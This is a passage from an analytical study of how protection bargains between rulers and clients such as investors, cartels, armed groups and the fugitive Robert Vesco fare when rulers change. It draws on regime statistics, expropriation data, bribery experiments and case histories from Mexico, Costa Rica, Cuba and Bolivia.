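Clients risk buying protection from a ruler who is about to fall, because he will be most eager to sell it when he has lost his other income, which is also when he is least likely to stay in power. In an oil state, that risk rises when oil prices slump. Clients are also at risk when prices are high, because the government is then more likely to nationalise their property.

### When the ruling group stays

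Arrangements made under a ruler can outlast his fall. After extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, another military man from Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime survived. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) define a regime by the rules about who can become leader and who influences policy, and they identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also brought down the regime.

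A client can therefore expect a deal with the whole ruling group to last longer than a deal with the ruler alone. If rulers changed at 15% a year and 45% of those changes replaced the group, the group's yearly risk of being replaced would be just under 7%. It would have a 71% chance of lasting five years and about a 50% chance of lasting ten. This probably understates the difference, because the 15% includes democracies, where leaders tend to change more often.

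But the bargain may not survive even if the group does. A new leader from the same party may want to put his own friends in charge of the port, or may never have received any of the money. Geddes and colleagues distinguish regimes in which a party or an army can restrain the leader from personalist ones, in which it can't. A bargain is probably safer when the leader can be restrained, because several powerful people are likely to know about it and have a share. A personalist leader can keep the whole payment, and then nobody else loses by cancelling the deal.

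When the regime falls, the client may face punishment as well as a new price for protection. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, the new rulers arrested most of the people still in the country who had held powerful positions under the Shah. Geddes and colleagues found preliminary evidence that dictators who lose power along with their regimes are more likely to be punished than those whose regimes survive. People who had paid such a dictator for protection would have reason to leave the country with him.

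Democracy seldom replaces a fallen autocrat. More than half of regime breakdowns led to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. A client whose protector is a dictator will therefore usually face another dictator after he falls, though perhaps one who represents the old protector's enemies.

### What governments seize

Hajzler and Rosborough (2016), in *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, counted 162 government seizures of foreign investments in 44 developing countries between 1990 and 2014. Almost a quarter were in Venezuela. Each seizure is a forced transfer of assets in one industry in one year, so it may cover several companies. About 44% of the seizures were in resource industries, mainly mining and petroleum, and another 11% were in public utilities. The number of seizures rose until 2010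 and then declined, broadly following mineral and energy prices.

Another 92 developing countries in the comparison had no seizures. Across both groups, there was about one seizure for every 21 country-years. If rulers in these countries changed at 16% a year, there would have been about 540 changes of ruler in the same period, more than three times the number of seizures. Most new rulers must therefore have let foreign companies keep their property.

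That is less reassuring for a smuggler than for an honest mining company. Hajzler and Rosborough found their cases in the international press and in published arbitration claims, and a client with an illegal business has good reason to avoid both. They also counted only forced transfers of ownership, so a new governor who doubled the bribe would not appear in the data.

The countries that seized assets were no more corrupt, on average, than those that did not. Hajzler and Rosborough used ratings from the PRS Group, which assesses political risk. They reversed its corruption scale so that it runs from 0 to 6, with higher numbers for more corrupt countries. The seizing countries averaged 3.65 and the others 3.67. The rating mainly covers high-level corruption, such as secret party funding and exchanges of favours. A second rating, of investment risk, runs from 0 to 12, with higher numbers for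 countries that are worse at enforcing contracts and letting investors take their profits home. The seizing countries averaged 5.36 and the others 5.21.

A clearer pattern appeared when Hajzler and Rosborough considered the two ratings together. They divided the 25 years into five-year periods and estimated how the number of seizures in a country varied with corruption and investment risk, allowing for its income, exports, democratic accountability and existing foreign investment. In their fullest model, one extra point of investment risk changes the logarithm of the expected number of seizures by

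−0.720 + 0.276 × corruption

In a very corrupt country with a score of 5, the estimate is 0.66, or about 93% more seizures for each point of risk. At 3.5, close to the average score, the increase is about 28%. At a score of 2, seizures fall by about 15%, but that estimate is too uncertain to show an effect. The link between weak protection and seizure is statistically significant only at scores above 3.5. The regressions therefore associate weak protection for investors with more seizures in corrupt countries, although the paper's abstract could give the impression that strong protection encourages them.

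The same coefficients link an extra point of corruption to more seizures where investment risk is above about 6.4, and to fewer where it is below. The average country is below that level. At a risk of 9, an extra point of corruption roughly doubles the expected number of seizures. These figures are simple calculations from the published coefficients, without an estimated margin of error, but they fit the idea that a bribe can buy some safety where other things already restrain the government. A bribe seems to be a poor substitute for those restraints where they are absent.

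The pattern has other possible explanations. The investment rating and the seizures come from the same five-year period, so PRS may have marked countries down because they had just seized assets. That would not by itself explain why the link is stronger in corrupt countries, though raters may be quicker to mark down a government they already distrust. Most countries also had fewer than five seizures in the period, so a few governments with many seizures could strongly influence the result.

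### Why a successor might cancel a secret deal

Investors have long worried about whether the officials they bribe will "stay bought", a phrase Hajzler and Rosborough take from Susan Rose-Ackerman's work on corruption. Her reasons for the worry were that a new government may refuse to honour its predecessor's promises, especially if voters suspect the deal was crooked, and that an official who takes one bribe has shown he is the sort of person who will ask for another.

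Hajzler and Rosborough modeled the danger from a new government. They start with a contract like Thomas and Worrall's, in which a small first investment limits the host's temptation to steal, but in their model the public owns the project and relies on officials to manage it. The public can see the payments but not the size of the investment. An honest official follows the contract and reports truthfully, while a corrupt one lets the company invest more than the contract allows, shares the extra profit with it, and reports the agreed amount.

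Thomas and Worrall's example shows why this is dangerous. The first investment of about $260,000 produces about $2 million in a good year, which only equals the value of the payments promised to the host. If a corrupt official lets the company invest the full $1 million, average yearly output rises by almost $1 million for an extra $740,000, so the company and the official have about $240,000 to share. But a good year now produces $4 million. If a new, honest official tells the public, the public can get twice as much by seizing the output as by keeping the contract.

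The secret deal therefore removes what made the contract safe. The company could have stayed within the limit and kept its assets, but the official had an incentive to help it go further and a good chance of being gone before the consequences came. In the model, the danger comes from people outside the deal. The official never seizes anything himself, because a seizure is too visible for him to steal any of the proceeds.

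The public's suspicion that some investors bribe officials can also reduce investment by honest ones. Suppose the public thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its official is corrupt and has let the company invest the full amount. In a good year, the public would expect to gain 0.2 × $4 million + 0.8 × $2 million, or $2.4 million, by seizing the output, which is more than the $2 million it would get by waiting. To remove the temptation, an honest company would have to cut its first investment to about $140,000, if the promised payments were still worth the same.

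Hajzler and Rosborough expect seizures to be more likely when the public has received only a small share of the profits and when there are allegations of past bribery. One of their cases is BSGR, a mining company that held iron-ore rights in Guinea. The government took over its operations amid allegations that the previous dictator had issued the rights in return for bribes. In April 2013 American authorities arrested a French businessman who had been an intermediary for BSGR, on charges of making illegal payments to the former president. According to media reports, the new government was also examining 18 other contracts that foreign mining companies had signed with earlier regimes.

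If the allegations were true, BSGR had paid a man whose signature protected it much less once he was gone. The payment would also have weakened the company's position by giving the next government a defensible reason to cancel the deal. Kenya had used a bribe to its own president against World Duty Free in much the same way.

A government that wants a mine back has a motive to accuse its predecessor of corruption, so the accusations alone prove little, but some have better support. After Venezuela nationalised a chemical and fertiliser company in 2010, a former co-owner received a four-year prison sentence in the United States for bribing Venezuelan officials. A government can also challenge a contract without alleging bribery. Russia's legislature had never approved the contract for Sakhalin II, the gas project that Shell lost to Gazprom, so President Yeltsin's successors could treat it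 as his personal gift to foreigners.

The regressions do not directly test whether new rulers cancel their predecessors' corrupt deals. They include ratings of corruption and risk, but not whether the ruler had changed or whether the company that lost its assets had paid anyone. They cannot show, for example, whether seizures are more common in the two years after a change of government. The evidence that successors cancel such deals comes from individual cases, which Hajzler and Rosborough chose because they illustrate the point.

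Hajzler and Rosborough also accept that a different theory fits their data. In a model by Koessler and Lambert-Mogiliansky, officials threaten to seize companies' assets in order to extract bribes, and they seize more where the assets are worth more. A client company would then have most to fear from the corrupt official it had already paid. Both theories may be correct, and a count of seizures by country cannot distinguish between them.

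Frequent changes of government do not necessarily lead to more seizures either. In a model by Azzimonti and Sarte, a government that may lose power before a project produces anything takes larger bribes at the start, and governments end up expropriating less. But the prospect of a large bribe would lead some investors to put in less money to begin with. The larger bribes resemble those that Mexican officials took in the 1990s. A client of such a government might avoid seizure but still pay more for protection than it was worth.

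### Armed groups and the states that sheltered them

An armed group that loses its protector may be destroyed. In *A Blessing or a Curse?*, David Carter (2012) studied 648 armed groups active between 1968 and 2006 to find out whether help from a foreign state kept them going. The yearly risk that the government they were fighting would destroy them was 114% higher for groups with shelter in a sponsoring state. After a sponsor had withdrawn its shelter, the risk was 267% higher than for groups that had never had a sponsor.

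These percentages describe relative risks, which can sound more alarming than they are. If a group without a sponsor had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year (an invented figure, for illustration), shelter from a sponsor would raise that chance to about 2.1%, and losing the shelter would raise it to about 3.7%. Over ten years, 90% of groups without a sponsor would escape destruction, compared with 81% of sheltered groups and 69% of those that had lost their shelter.

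Carter's explanation is that hosts inform on the groups they shelter. A host tends to know where a group's leaders live and how its fighters move. If the government under attack threatens to retaliate, the host can avoid this by passing on what it knows. Informing is easy to deny, and the host need not expel the group or admit to having helped it. In terms of the five endings, outside pressure leads to a betrayal.

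By contrast, groups that had a haven in a country whose government did not sponsor them had a lower risk of destruction. This gives some support to Carter's explanation. If bases abroad were dangerous in themselves, perhaps because they gave the enemy a target, these groups should have suffered too. A government that has no dealings with a group on its territory will usually know less about it and so have less information to sell.

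But the two kinds of haven may also differ in location. A group can often stay in a country without its government's help because it has chosen mountains or a border region that soldiers seldom reach. The same terrain would protect it from a foreign army. A government that sponsors a group is more likely to put it in a camp or a suburb of the capital, where it is easier to watch and to attack. An enemy's spies could then find the group without the host's help.

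A government will probably also try harder to destroy a group that has a foreign state behind it, since that group can do more damage. Shelter and money from a sponsor could therefore make a group more effective but also lead the government to send more soldiers against it.

The very high risk after sponsorship ends is even harder to interpret, because three explanations would produce the same figures. The former host may have told the group's enemy what it knew as part of a settlement, as Carter's explanation would predict. It may equally have abandoned a group that was already losing. Or the group may have been easy to catch, even if nobody informed on it, because it had to leave in a hurry without its money and had nowhere safe to go.

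Carter had no record of hosts informing on the groups they sheltered, so he inferred it from data on which groups had shelter and which were destroyed. This is not a serious criticism of the statistics, since a host that informs on a guest tries to leave no record. But the case for betrayal therefore depends on how well it explains the contrast between sponsors and other hosts. That contrast is suggestive, though a direct test would need evidence from inside the governments concerned, such as intelligence files showing who supplied the location of a camp and what they received for it.

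These groups also differ from the clients of a protection bargain. A host that sponsors an armed group usually gives it money or weapons to hurt an enemy, whereas a trafficker or a company pays its host. Both kinds of host have a reason to refuse when a foreign government asks for information, because the sponsor would lose a way to hurt its enemy and the paid host would lose income. Which host is more likely to keep protecting its guest probably depends on how much it gains from the guest and how easily it could find a replacement.

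The threat central to Carter's explanation may not work on every host either. A weak government that is paid to shelter a client may have little control over the area where the client lives, and may fear the client's gunmen more than a foreign air force. It could still sell information about the client, but it would have to be sure that the buyer would capture or kill him.

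## Experiments and natural experiments on replacing the official who was paid

The harm done by losing a protector is hard to isolate in national statistics because other things usually change when a ruler falls. The economy may be shrinking or a war going badly, and his clients may already be in trouble. In a laboratory, researchers can change the official and keep everything else the same. Mexican state elections allow a similar but less controlled comparison, because voters replaced the ruling party's governors in some states and kept them in others.

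### Bribing a stranger

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of civil servants in posts exposed to corruption. To test whether this would work, Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, had students in Bonn play a bribery game for money. One student played a firm and another an official. The firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the game's currency, to offer a bribe of up to 9. If the official accepted, she received three times the bribe. There was then a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned and drop out, representing getting caught.

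The official then chooses between an honest decision, which gives the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a corrupt one, which gives the firm 56 and the official 30 but takes 3 from each of the 16 other players in the room. The instructions do not mention bribery.

An official who cares only about the current round would keep the bribe and decide honestly, because the corrupt decision costs her 6 talers. A firm that expected this would send nothing. But if she will meet the same firm again, she has a reason to make the corrupt decision. With a bribe of 6, that decision leaves the official and the firm with 48 talers each, which is 12 more than she would earn in an honest round without a bribe. If she cheats the firm, she gains 6 talers once but risks losing 12 in every later round.

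Abbink compared 18 pairs who had stayed together for 30 rounds in an earlier experiment with 54 new students whom the computer paired at random in every round. The new players could not tell whether they had met their current partner before. This rotation cut the average bribe by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%.

Firms offered nothing in two-thirds of the rounds with rotation. When they did offer a bribe, rotated officials turned it down about as often as officials in fixed pairs, but were less likely to deliver what the firm had paid for.

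Later experiments also found that rotation made officials less likely to return favours for bribes, but its effect on firms varied. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* repeated the comparison in both countries and found that officials more often pocketed the bribe and gave nothing back when they faced strangers. The German firms anticipated this and paid less. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted bribes and made corrupt decisions less often.

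In Abbink's game, the official who takes the bribe also makes the decision, so nobody inherits a deal from a predecessor. The result is therefore better evidence about a ruler who expects to lose office soon than about his successor.

### Whether a promise binds the next person

Some people keep a promise even to someone they will never meet again. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) tested this in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* with a hold-up game that business students in Stockholm played once, anonymously. An investor could spend 60 kronor to create 100, and the partner then proposed how to divide the 100. If the investor rejected the proposal, the partner got nothing and the investor lost the 60 kronor. A selfish partner would offer almost nothing, so nobody should have invested.

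Without messages, 14 of 40 investors took the risk and lost an average of about 13 kronor. When the partner could send a message first, 16 of 30 invested and made an average of about 9 kronor. Ten of those 16 had received an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten partners kept their word. The increase in investment could have been due to chance, but the improvement in profits was statistically significant.

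Threats worked less well. In another version, the investor could send the note, and nine investors threatened to reject any offer below a stated amount. Five of their partners offered less, and four of those five investors accepted anyway.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Promises and Punishment*, ran a similar game with 200 people over 20 rounds. A message from the partner raised from 46.7% to 60.1% the share of games that ended in investment and a favourable split for the investor. Some partners broke their promises, and investors who had received a promise were more likely to retaliate by destroying the whole return, including their own share.

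The cost of retaliation seems to have mattered a great deal. In the games where the partner could take an extra $10, 89% of partners shared when retaliation would cost the investor $1, but 21% did when it would cost $5. The games also differed in how much the partner kept after sharing, so the cost of retaliation may not account for the whole gap. Still, a host is safer from revenge if it leaves the client a tolerable income, because a client who has lost nearly everything has little to lose by wrecking the rest.

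In those games the person who made the promise also decided whether to keep it, whereas after a succession someone else decides. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, recreated a version of this with 192 students in Jena. They first chatted in pairs, and most promised to be generous. The computer then picked one student in each pair to choose between keeping €14, which left the partner nothing, and keeping €10, which gave the partner a five-in-six chance of €12.

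Before the decision, the computer gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner, but the new partner did not know about the switch. Deciders who had made a promise kept it 73% of the time when they stayed with the same partner. When they were switched to a partner who had received a promise from someone else, they were generous only 54% of the time. They thought the new partner expected generosity about as much as the old one had, so disappointing someone evidently bothered them less when they had not made the promise themselves.

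Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021) found the opposite in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, a study of 226 students in Rome, where the figures were 74% and 70%. In Rome, only the decider could send a message. They suggest that the two-way chats in Jena felt more like agreements, and that people may feel bound by an agreement only if they took part in it.

A new ruler may not have promised anything to anyone, so the deciders who had made no promise are a closer match for him.

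| Decider's situation | Generous in Jena (Vanberg) | Generous in Rome (Di Bartolomeo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Had made a promise to this partner | 73% | 74% |
| Had made a promise to someone else; partner held a stranger's promise | 54% | 70% |
| Had made no promise; partner held a stranger's promise | 54% | 31% |
| Had made no promise; new partner held no promise | 56% | 39% |

A predecessor's promise did not make these people more generous in either city. Those in Rome may have been less generous to begin with, since only 29% of the deciders who made no promise were generous to their original partner. The Roman results suggest that a new protector might honor his predecessor's bargain with a client if he makes similar deals himself, but is unlikely to if he has never made one.

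### When Mexican states changed governors

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) ruled Mexico from 1929 and won every state governorship until it lost Baja California in 1989. Over the next 17 years, opposition parties took power in many other states. Trejo and Ley (2017) argue in *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?* that these defeats destroyed the protection that drug cartels had bought under the PRI.

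In *Fighting Turf Wars*, Trejo and Ley (2020) trace an arms race between cartels through six states, from Baja California in 1989 to Guerrero in 2005. In their account, officials in the state attorney's office and the state judicial police protected the cartels until an incoming opposition governor removed the top and middle ranks of both. Without protection from their rivals or the new authorities, the cartels built private militias. Once a cartel had secured its own territory, it sent its gunmen to seize territory from others. By 2006 the wars between cartels had killed more than 1,000 people, enough to meet a common threshold for a civil war.

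Trejo and Ley built a database of murders between cartels from 1995 to 2006 and found that these murders were strongly associated with the spread of opposition governors. They also used the synthetic-control method, which compares a state that changed parties with a weighted average of states that did not. Researchers choose the weights so that the average resembles the state before the change, and treat any later gap as the effect of the change. In *Why Cartels Went to War* (2020), they conclude from both analyses that the change of party caused the violence.

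The timing supports their argument. The federal government was not running a major campaign against drugs in the 1990s, and the states changed parties in different years, so a single national event could not easily explain the pattern. A general rise in violence does not explain it either. In a review of their book, Mauricio Rivera of the Peace Research Institute Oslo notes that Mexico's overall homicide rate fell steadily in the 1990s, even as the cartels went to war.

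Cartels fought across state borders, which weakens the comparison. A militia formed in one state could cause murders in a neighbouring state that still had a PRI governor, which would make the effect of losing the governorship look smaller than it was.

Baja California is also a difficult first case. In 1989, the year the PRI lost the state, Mexico's government arrested Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, the head of the Guadalajara cartel. His lieutenants divided up his territory, and the organisations they founded became bitter rivals. The split might have led to war in Tijuana under any governor. The murder data start in 1995, so they don't cover the years before the state government changed.

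Interviews with opposition governors help to explain how the protection ended. According to Trejo and Ley, the governors set off the wars unwittingly, simply by replacing officials. If so, a successor can end a protection bargain without rejecting it or even knowing its terms. But the governors may not be reliable witnesses, because one who had deliberately stopped protecting a cartel, perhaps in favour of its rival, would have good reason to call the result an accident.

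### Later tests, and Dell's close elections

*Land titling and political alternation* (Sanchez and Sarantides, 2025) uses the same murder data but compares municipalities instead of states. It adds a second cause, a programme that gave individual titles to land villages had held in common. Local bosses allied with the PRI had controlled much of this land. Once villagers held titles, cartels could more easily buy the land or extort it from them.

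Land titling combined with the election of an opposition mayor raised the probability of a cartel-related killing by about 2 percentage points, against an average probability of 2.3%. Without titling, a change of mayor had little effect. The link with killings was strongest when a municipality with titled land elected an opposition mayor and its state elected an opposition governor in the same year. Cartels were also more likely to move into these municipalities, often alongside rivals.

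This supports Trejo and Ley's account of lost protection but suggests that it explains only part of what happened. It also fits the idea that a client with several protectors can survive losing one. A cartel that lost the mayor could presumably still rely on the state police until it lost the governor too.

The economist Melissa Dell studied a later period, after President Felipe Calderón of the National Action Party (PAN) sent the army against the cartels in December 2006. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015), she compared municipalities where PAN mayoral candidates narrowly won with those where they narrowly lost. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should be otherwise alike. *Does cracking down on drug trafficking organization inadvertently cause violence to increase?* uses the same approach on 152 close races, of which the PAN won 72. Its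 two groups of municipalities had similar road networks and were similar average distances from the United States, about 708 and 735 kilometres.

Dell found that drug-related violence rose substantially after narrow PAN victories. Her evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the local cartel and that rivals then tried to take its territory. Pérez Ricart (2024) reviews other proposed causes of the violence after 2007, such as American guns and a higher price for cocaine. These should have affected places the PAN narrowly won and places it narrowly lost about equally.

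Dell's design identifies a cause more convincingly than Trejo and Ley's, but it identifies a different cause. A PAN mayor brought a harsher policy as well as new officials, and a PAN victory did not always mean a change of party. Dell's result is therefore better evidence of what happens when a government attacks a client than of what happens when a protector merely leaves.

### From students and provinces to weak governments

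In Mexico, protection depended on particular officials and did not pass to their successors. A new governor alone did not end it. PRI governors had always left after a single six-year term, and protection had survived those changes for decades. An opposition victory apparently ended it because the police and prosecutors who had taken the bribes left too.

Cartels that lost their protection armed themselves and fought instead of leaving. They had a strong reason to stay, because a smuggling route to the United States is valuable for its location. But murder counts leave out traffickers who quietly moved away or retired, so some clients may have left unnoticed. A client without a cartel's income or gunmen could not have made the same choice.

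The laboratory results are a weak guide to how often real bargains would fail. The students in Bonn earned about 36 marks (€18) on average, and none of them could hire gunmen or sell a partner to his enemies. Their partners were drawn at random every round, while about 16% of national leaders change each year. A real client can also usually find out who the new official is and offer him money before he makes any decisions. The experiments are more useful for identifying a motive, because officials delivered less when they did not expect to deal with the same client again, even though the stakes were small and nobody threatened them.

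The Mexican evidence involves real criminals and killings, but Mexico was a fairly strong state. A new governor could dismiss senior police officers and expect them to go. The president of a weak state may not dare to remove a colonel who controls a port, so the groups that pay the colonel might keep their protection through several changes of president.

On the other hand, a cartel that lost a governor might still have had allies in the federal government. When a national ruler and his security chiefs lose power together, the group they protected has no higher office to turn to. Its situation is closer to that of cartels in Mexican municipalities that lost their mayor and governor in the same year.

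## Case histories of protection lost when the ruler changed

A client can keep its protection for some time after its ruler leaves. The American fugitive Robert Vesco stayed in Costa Rica for four years after the president who had welcomed him left office. In Bolivia, cocaine traffickers helped put a general in power in 1980, but he lasted barely a year. The investors behind Próspera, a self-governing zone in Honduras, held guarantees written into law and are still trying to enforce them in late 2026.

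### Robert Vesco in Costa Rica

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Vesco of looting Investors Overseas Services, a group of mutual funds run from Geneva that he had taken over. According to *International Controls Corp. v. Vesco*, a 1974 ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the SEC alleged that he and his associates had gained control of more than $200 million held in banks from Luxembourg to Costa Rica. Press accounts usually put the sum at $224 million. He never returned to the United States to face trial, so both figures remain allegations.

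Robert Vesco arrived in Costa Rica in 1972 at the invitation of President José Figueres, according to The Tico Times' *Robert Vesco in Costa Rica* (2006). Bardach's *Vesco's Last Gamble* (1996) reports that he invested $2.1 million in one of Figueres's companies. In August 1973, the American embassy believed Vesco had rescued one of the president's firms, the chronically bankrupt San Cristóbal, according to the CIA's *The Vesco Factor in Costa Rican Politics* (1973).

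Figueres also received money personally. The SEC had documents showing deposits of $80,000 in his New York bank account, and its lawyers believed this money was separate from the San Cristóbal deal, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 47730 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. When the press reported $325,000, Figueres corrected the figure to $436,000, according to Time's *Robert Vesco*.

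Nobody seems to know how much Vesco spent in total. The embassy estimated between $25 million and $60 million, and the higher figure would have exceeded 5% of Costa Rica's gross national product. Time gives $13 million. Some of the money went into government bonds, and some probably went into a newspaper friendly to Figueres's National Liberation Party and into a housing venture run by his son-in-law. Figueres said more of the investment had gone to the opposition's side than to his own, and the embassy reported that observers saw this as Vesco's way to stay safe whichever party won the 1974 election.

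In return, Figueres gave Vesco shelter and spoke up for him abroad. He offered to mediate with the SEC if Vesco received immunity from prosecution, but the SEC refused. Vesco also held a Costa Rican diplomatic passport, and the foreign minister, Gonzalo Facio, admitted that Vesco had obtained it through Figueres. The U.S. State Department's *Costa Rica*, a collection of summarised telegrams, dates the first American attempt to extradite Vesco to June 1973. A Costa Rican court declined to issue an arrest warrant, and two appeals had failed by late July. No special law protected Vesco yet, but a local lawyer had warned the U.S. embassy that the conduct behind the fraud charge might not be a crime in Costa Rica.

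On 22 March 1974, shortly before his term ended, Figueres signed an extradition act that gave the president the final say. Costa Ricans called it the Vesco Law. Facio told American diplomats that it "was not intended to protect Vesco", a claim they found "hard to swallow".

Vesco's protection under the new law would soon depend on Daniel Oduber, who had won the February election for the same party and would have the final say as president. Vesco therefore needed Oduber's goodwill, and he may already have paid for it. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Luis Alberto Monge, the president of the legislature, told American diplomats over lunch that $4 million of Vesco's money had gone into the party's campaign. In exchange, Monge said, Oduber had agreed to keep Facio as foreign minister, accept a stiffer extradition law and give a senior post to Figueres's son-in-law.

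This is only an allegation. Monge was in Taiwan when the deal was supposedly made, and he was competing with Figueres for the leadership of the party. But Facio did stay on as foreign minister, and Figueres later told an American magazine that Vesco had financed a "major part" of Oduber's campaign. Oduber told the American ambassador that Vesco had made him very attractive offers and he had refused them all.

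### Why the first succession did not end the deal

Soon after taking office, Oduber published conditions for Vesco's stay, which the embassy thought were mainly meant to deflect criticism. By April 1975 he saw Vesco as a liability. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1343 From the Embassy in Costa Rica*, he said the affair could tear the country apart and had already stopped some German aid. He wanted Vesco gone, but only by legal means, and had turned down offers from other Latin American presidents to secretly take him out of the country. A few months earlier, he had told the embassy that the best solution would be for Vesco to go to a third country from which the United States could get him.

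Oduber told the ambassador that he had not acted sooner because an open fight with Figueres would have split their party. Figueres was no longer president, but he still had enough influence to make expelling Vesco politically risky for Oduber. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 100 From the Embassy in Costa Rica*, from January 1976, Oduber reports that Figueres seems less concerned with protecting Vesco and that he himself therefore feels freer to proceed. On 9 November Oduber signed a new extradition law to replace the 1974 act. The U.S. State Department's *Costa Rica* records the embassy's judgement that the main legislative obstacles to extradition were gone.

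Bardach dates the repeal of the Vesco Law to after the 1978 election, but telegrams from the time give an earlier date, down to the day it was signed. If the telegrams are right, Vesco lost the law's protection about eighteen months before he left the country. Courts had also refused to arrest him before the law was passed, so it probably did less to keep him safe than the reluctance of particular people to move against him. His protection was already weakening before the presidency changed hands, because the former president behind the bargain had lost interest.

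The second succession ended the arrangement. The embassy had predicted in 1973 that Vesco would become a campaign issue, and his spending made him hard to ignore. The Tico Times describes petitions from 216 prominent citizens and 5,000 others, and a presidential candidate who wrapped himself in the flag and fired 60 shots into the wall of Vesco's compound. Rodrigo Carazo won the 1978 election after promising to expel Vesco, who left three days before the inauguration. Carazo closed the borders to him, and the government rejected his application for citizenship.

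Vesco had paid people on both sides of politics, but this did not protect him. Money given to several parties protects a client only while none of them can win votes by attacking it. Once the client is notorious, the politicians it has paid have an extra reason to avoid it.

Vesco kept his freedom and apparently some property. The Spectator (1982) reported that he flew in that June, saying he needed surgery and hoping to return to his luxury ranch house. The cabinet met, told him to leave, and sent his doctor to operate in Nicaragua instead. The president by then was Monge, who belonged to Figueres's party and had told the American diplomats about the alleged campaign deal, but the party's return to power did not revive its old bargain. Bardach gives a version from Vesco's son Dan, who had been negotiating for his father's return and blamed him for embarrassing the new president by arriving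 three days after the inauguration.

### Lost protection under an unchanged ruler

Costa Rica was the only refuge Vesco clearly lost through an election. He went next to the Bahamas, where a newspaper publisher told Bardach that Vesco had taken over a bank and given unsecured loans to anyone in the government. The Bahamas had shut him out by 1982, although Lynden Pindling, the prime minister who had accommodated him, was still in office. Time links his departure to an alleged scheme to bribe the Carter administration into letting Libya buy military aircraft. He moved briefly to Antigua, fled after rumours of a raid, and spent some months in Nicaragua under an arrangement Figueres had negotiated with a Sandinista minister. He settled in Cuba later in 1982.

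The Cuban bargain lasted thirteen years, longer than any of the others, and Fidel Castro ruled throughout. Vesco's main contribution was persuading companies to send goods that the American embargo kept out, though he also paid the government about $5,000 a month in rent. In return he received a house near Castro's residential compound, a round-the-clock security detail and treatment in a hospital for important people.

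By the early 1990s Vesco was much less useful to the Cuban government. Bardach's account relies on his family and business partners, who had their own quarrels and interests, but its details support this. Vesco had told a friend that he was broke, and one source said he owed the government $50,000. He had reportedly persuaded officials to advance $1 million to a sham company that a former American prosecutor had set up to trap him. Foreign executives were now coming to Havana openly, so Cuba had less need for a fugitive middleman. Vesco then fell out over a supposed wonder drug with a partner, who says he sent a file of incriminating papers to the interior ministry.

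Cuban agents arrested Vesco on 31 May 1995. They first accused him of being a provocateur and foreign agent. In *Cuba jails US fugitive over 'miracle drug'*, Davison (1996) reports that prosecutors dropped that accusation shortly before the trial and charged him only with economic crimes. In August 1996 the court sentenced him to 13 years for fraud and illegal economic activity. He denied marketing the drug behind the government's back and pointed out that he had developed it in a state laboratory.

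Castro called the idea of handing Robert Vesco to the United States "immoral", and an American official told Bardach that Cuba had never offered to do so. Vesco's case therefore differs from those in which a host surrenders a client under pressure. The Associated Press found a burial record that dates his death to November 2007, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Financier Robert Vesco died in November, document says*.

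The loyalty formula fits this ending fairly well. Castro's hold on office had not visibly weakened, but the payments had shrunk. If a client's payments fall from 10 a year to 1, his value to a secure ruler falls from about 69 to about 7, so even a small annoyance can outweigh it. The Cuban case is also a rough check on the Costa Rican one. The same man lost his protection in Cuba while Castro was still in power, so a change of president cannot fully explain his troubles.

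### The traffickers who helped to install a general

Unlike Vesco, who had to accept whoever was in power, Bolivia's traffickers tried to choose their ruler. By most accounts, Roberto Suárez Gómez, the country's leading cocaine producer and a major supplier of Colombia's Medellín cartel, helped finance the coup that brought General Luis García Meza to power on 17 July 1980. The sum is uncertain, but Suárez reputedly earned $400 million a year at his peak, so he could have afforded a large one.

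The traffickers needed a friendly government quickly because an unfriendly one was about to take office. Hernán Siles Zuazo had come first in the election of 29 June with 38.7% of the vote. Nobody had a majority, so Congress was due to choose the president on 6 August, and Siles was the favourite. The coup came less than three weeks before that date.

Any promise to the traffickers was presumably spoken, but the appointments made it fairly clear. Colonel Luis Arce Gómez, Suárez's cousin, became interior minister and controlled the police. For a few months the traffickers had about as much protection as a client can hope for, because the ruler also owed them his position.

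The arrangement did not last. The United States refused to recognise García Meza's government and withheld aid, citing its links to the cocaine trade and its violence. Under pressure from Washington, Arce Gómez left the ministry in February 1981, after seven months. An army revolt in Santa Cruz forced García Meza to resign on 4 August 1981, 383 days after the coup. Drug money could enrich the officers who received it, but it was a poor substitute for foreign credit and recognition, and officers who received none had little reason to accept the country's isolation.

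García Meza's 383 days in power were short compared with Vesco's years in Costa Rica, but the coup may still have gained the traffickers time. Without it, they would probably have faced a Siles government in August 1980. Siles instead took office on 10 October 1982, so they gained up to 26 months of military rule, a little under half of it under García Meza. After a month of rule by a junta, he was succeeded by General Celso Torrelio, who had briefly been his interior minister, so part of the ruling group stayed in power. The traffickers may not have kept the same terms, however, because the later military governments wanted better relations with Washington.

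A client that installs its protector as ruler gains his loyalty, but he probably won't stay in power long. In the figures on leaders since 1945, about half of those who took power irregularly also lost it irregularly. The traffickers' help in Bolivia made García Meza loyal, but it also seems to have made him easier to remove, because his debt to them was a large part of what isolated him. One case cannot establish a rule, and a coup might have gone better for its criminal backers if they had stayed hidden.

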